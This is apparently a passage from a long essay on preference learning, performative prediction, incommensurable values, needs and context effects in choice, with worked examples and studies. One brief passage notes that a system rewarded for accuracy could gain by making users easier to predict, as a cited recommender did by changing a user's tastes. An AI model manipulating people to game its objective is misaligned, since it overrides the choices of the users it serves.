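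But the same purchases would fit shoppers who would love 24 jams if they had time to compare them. The prediction hasn't held up well either. In 2010 Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on the number of options and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. MacIntyre would expect this, because he thinks that even the best generalisations in social science have exceptions and that nobody can say exactly where they apply.

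### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

A published forecast can change what it predicts. If a traffic service predicts a jam on a bridge, drivers may avoid the bridge and prevent the jam. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast of people's behavior can be accurate even when people react to it. A forecaster who knows how people will react can look for a forecast that will still be true after they have reacted.

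Suppose a music service announces that a share p of its users will play a new song this week, and that the share who then play it is

outcome = 0.2 + 0.5p.

If the service announced 80 per cent, only 60 per cent would play the song. For the forecast to come true, it has to equal the outcome:

p = 0.2 + 0.5p, so 0.5p = 0.2 and p = 0.4.

If the service announces 40 per cent, exactly 40 per cent will play the song. Mathematicians call 0.4 a fixed point of the formula.

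A fixed point always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If the forecast is 0, the outcome can't be lower, and if it is 1, the outcome can't be higher, so the two must be equal somewhere from 0 to 1. Without continuity, there may be no fixed point. For example, if everyone goes to a bar when the forecast is that half of them or fewer will go, and nobody goes when the forecast is higher, every forecast will be wrong.

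Even when a fixed point exists, a forecaster may not find it by trial and error. Suppose the share of drivers who take a bridge is 0.9 − 1.5p, or 0 where the formula gives a negative number. The fixed point is 0.9 ÷ 2.5 = 0.36. A service that doesn't know the formula might simply use each outcome as its next forecast, with these results:

| Round | Song forecast | Song outcome | Bridge forecast | Bridge outcome |
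|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.225 |
| 4 | 0.450 | 0.425 | 0.225 | 0.563 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.413 | 0.563 | 0.056 |

The song forecasts approach 0.4 because each round halves the distance. The bridge forecasts start only 0.04 from the fixed point, but each round multiplies the distance by 1.5 and moves the forecast to the other side. Eventually the service alternates between predicting an empty bridge, which 90 per cent of drivers then take, and predicting 90 per cent, which leaves the bridge empty.

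Smaller corrections would solve the problem. If the service moved its forecast only halfway towards each outcome, the forecast would go from 0.40 to 0.35, then to about 0.363, and soon settle at 0.36.

Public forecasts can therefore be accurate despite mutual second-guessing. But the method depends on people reacting the same way each time, and rivals trying to be unpredictable may change their tactics once they know how the forecast works.

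An accurate forecast can also give a misleading picture of what people want. When the music service announces that 40 per cent will play the song, 40 per cent do. Only 25 per cent would have played it if the service had announced 10 per cent, so some of the 40 per cent play it because of the announcement.

### When retraining settles

Machine learning researchers call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out a theory of such predictions in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Birhane quotes some of their examples in *Automating Ambiguity* (2021): traffic forecasts change which routes drivers take, recommendations shape what people consume, and share price predictions affect trading.

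When people's behaviour changes, developers often retrain their models, which means fitting them again to the latest data. If the model's own predictions caused the change, the retrained model may cause another one. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if

ε < γ ÷ β.

Here ε measures how much the data shift when the model changes. The training loss must curve upwards around its lowest point, so that one version of the model is clearly best, and γ measures how strongly it curves. The slope of the loss must also change smoothly as the data and the model change, and β limits how quickly it changes. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle on one model.

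If the model minimises squared error, as in the song and bridge examples, γ ÷ β is 1. Since ε is 0.5 for the song and 1.5 for the bridge, the guarantee covers only the song. Large neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover recommender systems built on them.

A stable model fits the behaviour of the people it has influenced. Developers who test it on new data may therefore find nothing to correct, even if it has changed what people choose. A system rewarded for accuracy could also score higher by making people easier to predict, much as Carroll and colleagues' recommender gained by converting Bob.

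### The Music Lab experiment

People can make one another's choices unpredictable even when no one has published a forecast, as Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found in 2006. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly from a site popular with teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the rest among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads.

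The researchers measured each song's appeal by the downloads of people who saw no download counts. The same song could be a hit in one of the eight worlds and a failure in another, whereas it would have done about equally well in all of them if appeal alone had determined success. In an example Watts later gave, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro ranked 26th for appeal but came first in one world and 40th in another. A song in the top five for appeal had only about a 50 per cent chance of finishing in the top five in a given world.

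Social influence also increased the gap between hits and failures. Both this gap and the unpredictability were greater when the website listed songs in order of downloads than when it arranged them randomly in a grid.

Even with more data about the songs or the listeners' tastes, a forecaster could not have predicted in which world "Lockdown" would become a hit. The songs were the same in every world, and random assignment made the listeners similar on average. The worlds diverged because of who arrived early and what they happened to choose. Someone who had watched the early downloads could have made a better forecast. Appeal still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. The participants were mostly young and didn't know the bands, so other people might rely less on download counts when choosing familiar music.

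Salganik and Watts (2008) later ran a version with 12,207 participants and reversed the popularity ranking, so the least popular songs appeared most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became at least partly real. The very best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall.

A machine that learned from downloads in one world would recommend "Lockdown" to everyone, while a machine in another would hardly ever recommend it. The two groups of users began with similar tastes, and both machines would have accurate records of what their users had chosen.

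### Birhane's objection to classifying people

Birhane argues that machines that classify people impose an order that people don't have. People keep changing in response to others and to their surroundings, and the same park bench can mean different things to a skateboarder, a homeless person and a casual visitor. Where a category begins and ends therefore depends on the modeller's purpose. Birhane cites an example in which the best model of a human being can be a portrait for remembering a friend, a shop mannequin for buying clothes or a pig for studying biology.

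Birhane concludes that it is impossible in principle to predict precisely what a person will do. Birhane draws on the philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that a perfect model of a complex system would have to be as complex as the system itself. Any simpler model leaves something out, and nobody can be certain that the omission is irrelevant.

A forecast doesn't require a perfect model of everything. People can predict the tides without modelling every wave. Birhane doesn't oppose all prediction, and accepts that forecasters may be able to predict how someone will generally behave in a particular setting. Lohse defends only rough forecasts. They disagree about whether more precise forecasts are impossible or merely difficult. Failed forecasts, including the poor predictions of individual lives that Birhane cites, can't settle this alone.

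The objection to classification holds even if prediction is possible. Amazon trained a hiring tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and abandoned it in 2018 after discovering that it discriminated against women. The tool had found a real pattern in the company's past, but that pattern was poor evidence of who could do the job.

A classification can also help make itself true. If software sends more police to a poor neighbourhood, they will probably record more crime there, even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere. The new records will seem to confirm the prediction, and retraining the software on them may preserve it.

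Birhane also worries about people who might otherwise have done something unexpected. If a system offers a man only what similar people have liked, he has fewer chances to discover that he likes something else, and his choices will make its predictions about him look correct. Developers can check for this by occasionally recommending things at random and seeing what he chooses, although some of those recommendations will be bad.

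## The case that values and needs are not preference rankings

For the woman with the delivery app, the burger ranks first on taste, the soup on conscience and the fish on health. To combine these rankings into one, someone has to decide how much taste is worth a given amount of guilt or damage to her gut.

Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that there is often no correct rate for trading one value or need against another, and that a ranking leaves out the reasons behind it. If so, a machine could fit a person's ranking perfectly and still have the wrong kind of model of what that person needs and values.

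AI researchers often treat values and preferences as the same thing. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Most of the papers didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues found the papers through citations of four influential works, three of which are about training systems on human preferences or feedback, so their sample probably overstates how often researchers do this.

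### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his elderly mother. The student found neither option better. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses a standard argument to show that he need not have found them equal either:

1. The student doesn't prefer fighting to staying, or staying to fighting.
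2. Suppose he learns that he could contribute slightly more to the fight than he had thought. He prefers this improved version of fighting to the original one.
3. If fighting and staying had been equally good, the improved version would now be better than staying.
4. He still doesn't prefer it to staying, so the two options were not equal.

Philosophers call such options incommensurable. A utility function can't represent them, because of any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal.

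A minority of philosophers reply that one option is better and the student doesn't know which. A small improvement to one option would then leave him undecided because it is smaller than his uncertainty about how the options compare. Wang answers that the choice would stay hard even if the student could foresee exactly what he would achieve and how his mother would fare. This rules out ignorance of the consequences as the explanation, but the student could still be ignorant of how much each consequence matters.

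Everyday options can be incommensurable too. Wang imagines a traveller choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is better value, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. If she books Lisbon, she may have preferred it all along. She may also have found the cities incommensurable and picked one arbitrarily, or thought longer and formed a preference. The booking looks the same in all three cases, and a machine that learns from it will raise Lisbon's score.

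Choices between several pairs of options can show that a single score for each option doesn't explain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 travellers choose Lisbon over Barcelona, and 52 do when the Lisbon trip costs £20 less. When the same travellers compare the two Lisbon trips, 99 choose the cheaper one. The Bradley–Terry model gives Lisbon and Barcelona equal scores because travellers split evenly between them at the original price. It therefore predicts that the cheaper Lisbon trip will beat Barcelona as often as it beats the more expensive Lisbon trip, 99 times in 100, but only 52 travellers choose it over Barcelona.

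Incommensurability would explain these figures, but so would differences in how travellers weigh money and architecture, even if each traveller has a complete ranking. Wang accepts that choices alone can't distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones. Saravanan and colleagues suggest letting raters say they have no preference, but this would still group together people who find two answers equal, find them incommensurable or are unsure. Developers could offer a separate box for each reason, but Wang doubts most people could tell the reasons apart without training.

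As a possible solution, Wang proposes giving a machine several utility functions that weigh a person's aims slightly differently. If the same option scores highest on every function, the machine chooses it. If not, it treats the choice as hard. Suppose Barcelona scores 5 for value and 8 for architecture, and Lisbon scores 5 for architecture. One function weights value at 0.4 and architecture at 0.6, and the other reverses the weights.

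| Lisbon's score for value | Totals with 0.4 on value (Lisbon, Barcelona) | Totals with 0.6 on value (Lisbon, Barcelona) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6.2, 6.8 | 6.8, 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 8.5 | 6.4, 6.8 | 7.1, 6.2 | Hard choice |
| 10 | 7.0, 6.8 | 8.0, 6.2 | Lisbon |

A small improvement to Lisbon leaves the choice hard and a large one settles it, as in the student's case. But someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. If the range of weights is too narrow, the machine will treat hard choices as easy, and if it is too wide, the machine will hardly ever choose. Wang proposes the idea but has not tested it.

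### Four premises behind preference-based training

Incommensurable options are one part of a broader critique. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that most work on aligning AI relies on at least two of these premises:

1. People act roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems accordingly.
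3. A system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences.
4. A system that serves several people should satisfy their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite biases and incommensurable values against the claim about how people act, but their main objection is that preferences are built from reasons. Suppose two customers always order the lentil soup over the burger, one because she won't eat animals and the other because it is cheaper. They rank the dishes identically, but if the restaurant adds a chicken soup at half the price, we need to know their reasons to predict which of them will want it. Reward functions usually add up separate rewards for each moment, so they can't easily express the value of keeping a promise. Whether an action keeps a promise depends on what someone said earlier.

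Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three steps. A person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against one another where she can, and then acts on a ranking that may be incomplete. A defender of utility functions could treat each value as a weighted feature, as the models of hotel and car choices do, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this is too simple for a value such as helpfulness. To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action made it easier.

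A well-known argument supports the premise about rationality. Suppose a traveller has no preference between Lisbon and Barcelona and holds a discounted ticket to Lisbon. She agrees to swap it for Barcelona, and later agrees to swap Barcelona for Lisbon at full price. She found each swap acceptable, but she is now paying full price for a trip she already had at a discount. Some decision theorists conclude that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a reply by Elliott Thornley and others, who argue that she can avoid the loss by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. This requires her to remember her earlier options, but not to have a complete ranking.

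Even a complete preference ranking could be a terrible one. Expected utility theory explains how to pursue preferences but places few limits on which ones to have.

Serving a person's preferences is difficult when they change over time or differ between settings, because the system has to choose which ones to satisfy. People also adapt their preferences to what is available, as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued. A girl whose family has never let her attend school may stop wanting to go, and a system that served her preferences would not help her attend.

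The case for adding up many people's preferences rests partly on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the system all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs, and the system favours whatever everyone favours, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

The theorem doesn't apply if people's preferences are incomplete. Developers can also add up answers to the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The total measures how much users would enjoy it, but not whether it would be fair to the writers. A developer who cared about fairness might give copyright holders a veto.

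### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their role, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards. They think developers already do something like this. Raters who judge how well an answer follows instructions are applying a standard for good answers, so their choices are evidence more about that standard than about what they would enjoy.

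A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the standard of a good human assistant. A good assistant is unsure what someone wants and doesn't assume that a preference in one setting holds in another. It informs a person facing a hard choice and leaves the decision to them. It puts someone's values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and it refuses to harm other people. An app built this way might ask the woman who orders burgers whether she wants help eating less meat, without hiding the burgers from her.

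Wang objects that the norms of a role can be incommensurable too. A good assistant should be both honest and kind, for example, but when a novelist asks for its opinion of a weak first chapter, a slightly kinder reply might be no better or worse overall than a blunter one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can say that an assistant should leave hard choices to the user. That works for the choice between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not here, because the assistant has to word the reply itself. Wang also argues that preference data will remain important because they are plentiful and because approaches that depend on experts are less democratic.

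The disagreement with ordinary preference learning is smaller for narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single score can be adequate when people are willing to trade one aim off against another, as when they weigh quality against price when buying groceries, but they object to using such a score across someone's whole life.

### Thick models of value

A system that gives values priority over passing requests has to tell the two apart. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preference models can't do this, because a ranking mixes values with impulses, social pressure and addiction. Suppose a man joins a social network to keep up with his friends and ends up scrolling for four hours a night. A model of his choices will rank scrolling first. The company may then count his hours as engagement and report them to investors as growth, although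 he would say the app has left him less time for his friends.

Economists have tried to repair preference models by excluding choices that people make under conditions such as addiction. Edelman and colleagues reply that nothing in the models determines which conditions to exclude. That decision requires a view about what is good for people, the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

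Many developers now write values down as principles for a language model to follow, such as "be helpful". Edelman and colleagues think these principles are too loose. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, it could count as helpful to supply them, to refuse, or to explain the ideas without giving the answers.

They propose "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "honest" does, whereas "better" only evaluates. A thick model restricts what can count as a value without dictating which values people should hold. Edelman and colleagues describe several kinds of restriction:

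- A value has to be part of living well and not just a means to something else, which would exclude acquiring wealth.
- It has to be connected to real situations that people have faced or to reasons they accept.
- It has to remain useful across different people and circumstances, as honesty tends to.
- A new value has to improve on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. Someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the listener, which explains when each should come first.

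In moral graph elicitation, a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how a chatbot should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The model asks what people would pay attention to in choosing a reply, whereas a preference survey would ask whether the chatbot should recommend having the baby. Someone might mention whether the words were kind or supportive. This avoids slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice", but people on opposite sides could agree about kindness and still disagree about what the chatbot should tell her. The model may also influence the answers. Edelman and colleagues themselves warn that in long conversations with a model, it becomes hard to distinguish what people want from suggestions they merely accept.

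The main objection to thick models is that there is little to test. Edelman and colleagues concede that these models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations, whereas preference models already help to run kidney exchanges, assign school places and train chatbots. Researchers could compare the two by using each to infer the values of people like the man who scrolls, then asking those people, after time to reflect, which account they endorse. Without such results, the example of addiction shows that preference models leave something out, but not that thick models would capture it.

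### What makes something a need

Unlike values, needs don't have to depend on what a person thinks. The philosopher David Wiggins points out that someone can want a pill because he believes it is a painkiller, even if it is made of sugar. But if he needs it because it is a painkiller, it has to be one. Similarly, someone with coeliac disease needs gluten-free food even if she has never heard of gluten.

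The philosopher Brian Barry doubted that needs have any special importance, arguing that people always need things for some purpose and that only the purposes matter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Wiggins replies that "need" has two senses. In the first, an arsonist needs a match to start a fire, but that gives nobody a reason to hand him one. In the second, as when someone needs food or medicine, the purpose of avoiding harm is already part of what "need" means. Wiggins gives most weight to needs where the harm would be serious, the situation can't easily be changed and hardly anything else would do.

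On Wiggins's account, a person needs something only if they have it in every realistic future in which they escape harm. Colton (2023), in *To Have a Need*, finds a problem with this. Suppose someone wakes up in the desert at sunset in shorts and a T-shirt. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would save them. Since any one of these would be enough, Wiggins's account implies that they need none of them in particular. Colton instead starts by asking whether the person's life would go worse without the thing than with it. Colton also counts protection against risks, such as a seat belt, as a need, even though most journeys end safely without one.

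Sceptics point out that people disagree about what they need, and that wants can turn into needs, as internet access has for many people. Defenders reply that general needs can take different forms in different places. Everyone needs protection from disease, but only some people need mosquito nets.

James Griffin raises a harder objection. He imagines a group of scholars who can have either exercise equipment, which they need for their health, or a library extension, which they want more. It would be odd to insist on the equipment. So even a correct judgement about a need doesn't settle what a machine should do, and an app that replaced every burger with fish would override the woman's decisions about her own life.

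### An algorithm that used cost to represent need

Many American health systems offer extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex illnesses. One widely used commercial algorithm selected these patients by predicting how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues tested the algorithm on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent.

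The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, which the researchers attributed partly to unequal access to care. They estimated that selecting equally sick patients from both groups would have raised the Black share of automatic selections from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

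Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new algorithms on the same kinds of records, without using patients' race. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in national data on about 3.7 million patients, in which Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A version that predicted a combination of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758.

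The repair supports the view that better models can remove most errors. The developers could keep a single score and similar data, and much of the bias disappeared when they predicted something closer to need. But better predictions of cost would not have revealed the mistake, because the original predictions were already accurate. Someone had to judge that illness is a better measure of need than spending.

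Counting illnesses misses anything that doctors haven't diagnosed, so the woman with coeliac disease would appear healthy. The patients with the most illnesses may also not be the ones whom extra nursing would help most. There is also no settled definition of a medical need. *Medical need and health need* considers whether medicine has to be a possible way of meeting the need, the best way or the only way.

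Later work found a similar problem with the grades radiologists give knee X-rays. Black patients tend to report more knee pain than white patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict patients' reports of pain from their X-rays. Radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 per cent. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grades missed. In this case, patients' reports were a better training target than radiologists' grades.

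### Dreyfus and Weizenbaum

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on having a body and a sense of what matters in a situation, which programmers can't write down as rules. He also thought that people often don't know what they need until they find it. Someone may feel restless for years and recognise what was missing only after falling in love or taking up a new kind of work. If so, people have no ready-made list of needs for a machine to find.

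Much of his case against machine skill no longer holds. Computers beat the best human chess players, and language models hold conversations without hand-written rules. But his point about needs doesn't depend on what computers can do.

In the 1960s, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a machine without a human life could not fully understand people, and should not replace a therapist or a judge. Modern chatbots can discuss a patient's troubles in far more detail than ELIZA could, so poor conversation is now a weak argument against them. But Weizenbaum held that people should keep some decisions for themselves even if machines become able to make them.

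## How large context effects are outside the laboratory

In the Paris and London example, a decoy changed which trip a machine would book. How much this matters in practice depends on how often and how strongly real menus affect people's choices. Context effects that are small, or regular enough to correct, are compatible with the view that better models can recover people's preferences. The argument that the menu helps to create the preference depends on the effects being common in shops, on websites and in the ratings that train chatbots.

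### The replication dispute of 2014

Most experiments on the attraction effect describe every feature with a number. A toaster oven might have a durability rating of 7.2 and an ease-of-cleaning rating of 5.5. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) suggested that the effect may occur only with descriptions like these. Someone buying a television usually looks at the picture instead of reading a score for it.

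Frederick and colleagues ran 19 experiments in which not every feature of the options was described by numbers. Some people chose between an apple and an orange, and others chose from the same two fruits plus a mouldy orange. Another group tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, with or without a half-strength grape version. The researchers found no attraction effect in any of the 19. In the clearest change, which went the other way, the share choosing Volvic water fell from 70 to 52 per cent when they added a bottle called Duck Fart Spring Water. They also failed to reproduce five earlier findings of the effect with more realistic options.

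They then changed only the presentation. In one experiment, 507 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of $197 and a 28 per cent chance of $516. The decoy was a 23 per cent chance of $507, which is worse than the riskier gamble. When people read the chances as numbers, the decoy raised the riskier gamble's share from 14 to 28 per cent. When they saw the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, its share was 24 per cent without the decoy and 26 per cent with it. In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, its share was 21 per cent without the decoy and 37 per cent with it when people read numbers, and 34 and 35 per cent when they saw wheels.

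The wheels also changed people's choices when there was no decoy, raising the riskier gamble's share from 14 to 24 per cent in one experiment and from 21 to 34 per cent in the other. A machine that learned from choices made with the wheels would avoid the decoy's influence, but it would infer that people are more willing to take risks than a machine that learned from choices made with the numbers.

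A companion paper by Yang and Lynn, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014), reported 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 kinds of product. Only 11 succeeded, significantly fewer than expected from the size of the studies. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions both made the effect smaller.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto, who first reported the attraction effect in 1982, replied in the same journal. They argued that the effect is robust when experimenters keep the essential conditions of the original studies. Under those conditions, people notice that the decoy is worse than one of the other two options, and they don't already have a strong preference between those two.

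Some of the 19 experiments probably broke these conditions. In one, 13 per cent of people chose the hotel room that was meant to be inferior, so they can't have seen it as inferior. In another, adding a watery grape drink won't make someone who loves cherry switch to grape. But the reply doesn't explain the gambles so easily. People rarely chose the decoy, whether they saw numbers or wheels. Frederick and colleagues also asked another group to estimate the chances from wheels, and that group's average estimates were almost exactly right.

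The reply also limits how far critics of preference learning can rely on the effect. If the effect occurs only when people lack firm preferences, it should matter less for someone ordering her usual supper than for someone comparing two chatbot answers she has never seen. A more recent paper, *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*, describes the effect as relatively robust but dependent on the task and the materials. Researchers often find it when the options are presented as numbers, but it is typically weaker with pictures, and sometimes the decoy helps the rival option instead.

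### Decoys in real sales

Shop records can show whether decoys affect people who are spending their own money. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 loyalty-card customers of a British grocery chain. They measured quality by average ratings on Vivino, a wine review app. They picked 20 pairs of popular wines. In each pair, one wine was cheaper, the other had better ratings, and the two sold about equally often.

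The records didn't show what was on the shelves, so the researchers treated all the wines a shop sold on one day as that day's menu. They looked for menus in which one wine of a pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines. They estimated that this raised the cheaper wine's share of the pair's sales from 50 to about 52 per cent, and the better-rated wine's share from 50 to about 51. The effect grew with the proportion of other wines that the favoured wine beat.

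An effect of one or two percentage points is far smaller than the doubling in the numerical gambles, and it nearly disappeared among frequent wine buyers. Both main views of context effects can explain this, since frequent buyers may have better estimates of each wine's worth or more settled tastes. They may also judge wines by their own experience, so that Vivino's ratings describe their options less well. In Liu and Trueblood's counting jobs, by contrast, context effects continued after people had tried the jobs.

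The true effect of a decoy could be larger or smaller than these estimates. Wines that nobody bought left no record, so the worst decoys are missing from the inferred menus. But in a neighbourhood that likes cheap wine, that preference affects both which wines appear on the menu and which wine of a pair sells better. Devine and colleagues adjusted for the number of wines, their prices and ratings, and whether it was the weekend, but not for the shop.

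A randomised experiment avoids this problem because it assigns each person a menu at random. Ismaël Rafai and colleagues ran a large one on a flight comparison website, published in 2022, and found no attraction effect among the recommended flights. Other studies of real markets have found one. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences Elicited with Choice*, which appeared in *Management Science*, cites decoy effects in sales of diamonds and pork, and the use of decoys to encourage bowel cancer screening. The size of the effect evidently varies between markets, so we can't apply a figure from wine to films or chatbot answers.

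### Whether a model needs to know the menu

A lack of attraction effects doesn't prove that Luce's axiom holds. In Frederick and colleagues' hotel experiment, 70 per cent of people chose the better of two rooms. When a decoy was added, 67 per cent chose the better room, 20 per cent the cheaper one and 13 per cent the decoy. The better room's share fell slightly, so there was no attraction effect, but its odds against the cheaper room rose from about 2.3:1 to about 3.4:1. Only 129 people took part, so the rise may be due to chance. If it were real, it would mislead a machine that assumed the odds stay fixed when an option is added.

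Trueblood, Holmes and Hayes (2023), in *Contextual Sensitivity in Naturalistic Multi-alternative Choice*, asked whether people judge realistic options by comparing them with one another, whichever way the comparison changes their choices. Models of choice take numbers as input, and a photograph of a flat doesn't come with any. They took the numbers from machine learning models, which can turn a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures.

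The three researchers' later work compares models that include the menu with models that leave it out. The economist Josh Schwartzstein discussed this work at a University of Chicago workshop in June 2025. If menus change how people weigh an option's features, as in Tomlinson and Benson's model, then models that include the menu should predict people's choices better.

According to Schwartzstein (2025), in *Discussion of “Leveraging Cognitive-inspired Machine Learning to Understand Multi-attribute Preference Construction”*, models without context predicted choices as well as models with it. The study concludes that preferences in realistic choices are "largely insensitive to the context created by the choice set". It still describes preferences as constructed, from a few features that combine nonlinearly. People could therefore form a preference on the spot and still form the same one whatever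 the other options were.

This is the most direct support so far for using simple models on realistic choices, but Schwartzstein offers several other explanations. The laboratory effects may come from unusual menus that seldom occur among realistic options. Laboratory experimenters may also find it easier to control what people think about, and the stakes in their experiments are usually low. He suggests using the embeddings to find realistic menus where a theory predicts a strong context effect, then testing people on them.

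Average accuracy can hide an effect that occurs on only a few menus. Suppose, with invented figures, that people split evenly between two options on 95 per cent of menus, and that a decoy changes the split to 60–40 on the remaining 5 per cent. A model that always predicts an even split has an average log loss of 0.693. A model that predicts the correct split on every menu has an average log loss of 0.692. The two would look equally good in most studies, but a shop that learned to exploit the decoy could put it on every menu.

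### Asking for a price instead of a choice

The *Management Science* paper tests whether context affects people less when they say how much they would pay than when they choose. Someone choosing between two used cars may compare them only with each other. Someone naming a price for each is more likely to think of what similar cars cost elsewhere, which should reduce the influence of the options offered. This can help only if the features in question affect market prices. The size of a flat affects its rent, for example, but whether its building is Federalist or Greek Revival makes little difference.

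The paper reports 22 studies, three of which used decoys. In one, people considered a five-star restaurant 25 minutes away and a four-star restaurant 15 minutes away. The decoy was a one-star restaurant, also 15 minutes away. The figures below show how many people favoured the target, meaning that they chose it, rated it as the likelier choice (for the flats), or offered more money for it than for its rival.

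| Options | Favoured by choice: without decoy, with decoy | Favoured by price: without decoy, with decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 33%, 63% | 2%, 6% |
| Flats | 52%, 73% | 81%, 77% |
| Restaurants, other ratings and distances | 30%, 52% | 91%, 92% |

The flats give the best support for the theory, because a decoy that raised the target's share by 21 points in choices had no significant effect on prices. The first pair of restaurants is less convincing, because almost nobody would pay more for the four-star restaurant, so its share had little room to change. The shift in log-odds is about 1.1 for prices and 1.2 for choices, though the figure for prices is based on only a handful of people.

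The same pattern appeared when the researchers changed the timing of a reward. Offered two macarons now or three in a week, 43 per cent of people chose three. When both deliveries were almost a year away, 88 per cent did. When people named prices instead of choosing, the figures were 76 and 88 per cent.

The prices people say they would pay are steadier than their choices, but the two differ. Without a decoy, a third of people would go to the closer four-star restaurant, but only 2 per cent would pay more for it than for the alternative. People naming prices may have been estimating what a restaurant of that quality usually charges, which is a poor guide to where they want to eat tonight. A machine that relied on these prices would be less affected by decoys, but it would give more weight to whatever the market pays for. Prices also have a distortion of their own, since people overpriced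 the long shots in Lichtenstein and Slovic's earlier work on bets.

### Near-copies in Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed language models, and vote for the better one or call a tie. The site gives each model a single Bradley–Terry score, and these scores imply odds even for pairs that nobody has compared. If model A beats B at odds of 2 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1.

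Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, a preprint of November 2026, tested such predictions on 1.8 million votes for 129 models. They expected errors for closely related models. Two versions of a model share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a vote between them depends on the few details in which they differ, and the better one should win more consistently than its score implies. The researchers measured this with a multiplier, k:

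log-odds that A beats B = k × (A's score − B's score).

For unrelated models, k is set to 1. A k of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55 to 57 per cent, or from 70 to 76 per cent.

| Relation between the models | Votes from 2023–24, ties left out | Votes from 2023–24, ties included | Votes from 2025, ties left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
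| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.17 |

For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 8-billion version in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, leaving out ties. Their results against other models implied that the larger version would win 60.3 per cent.

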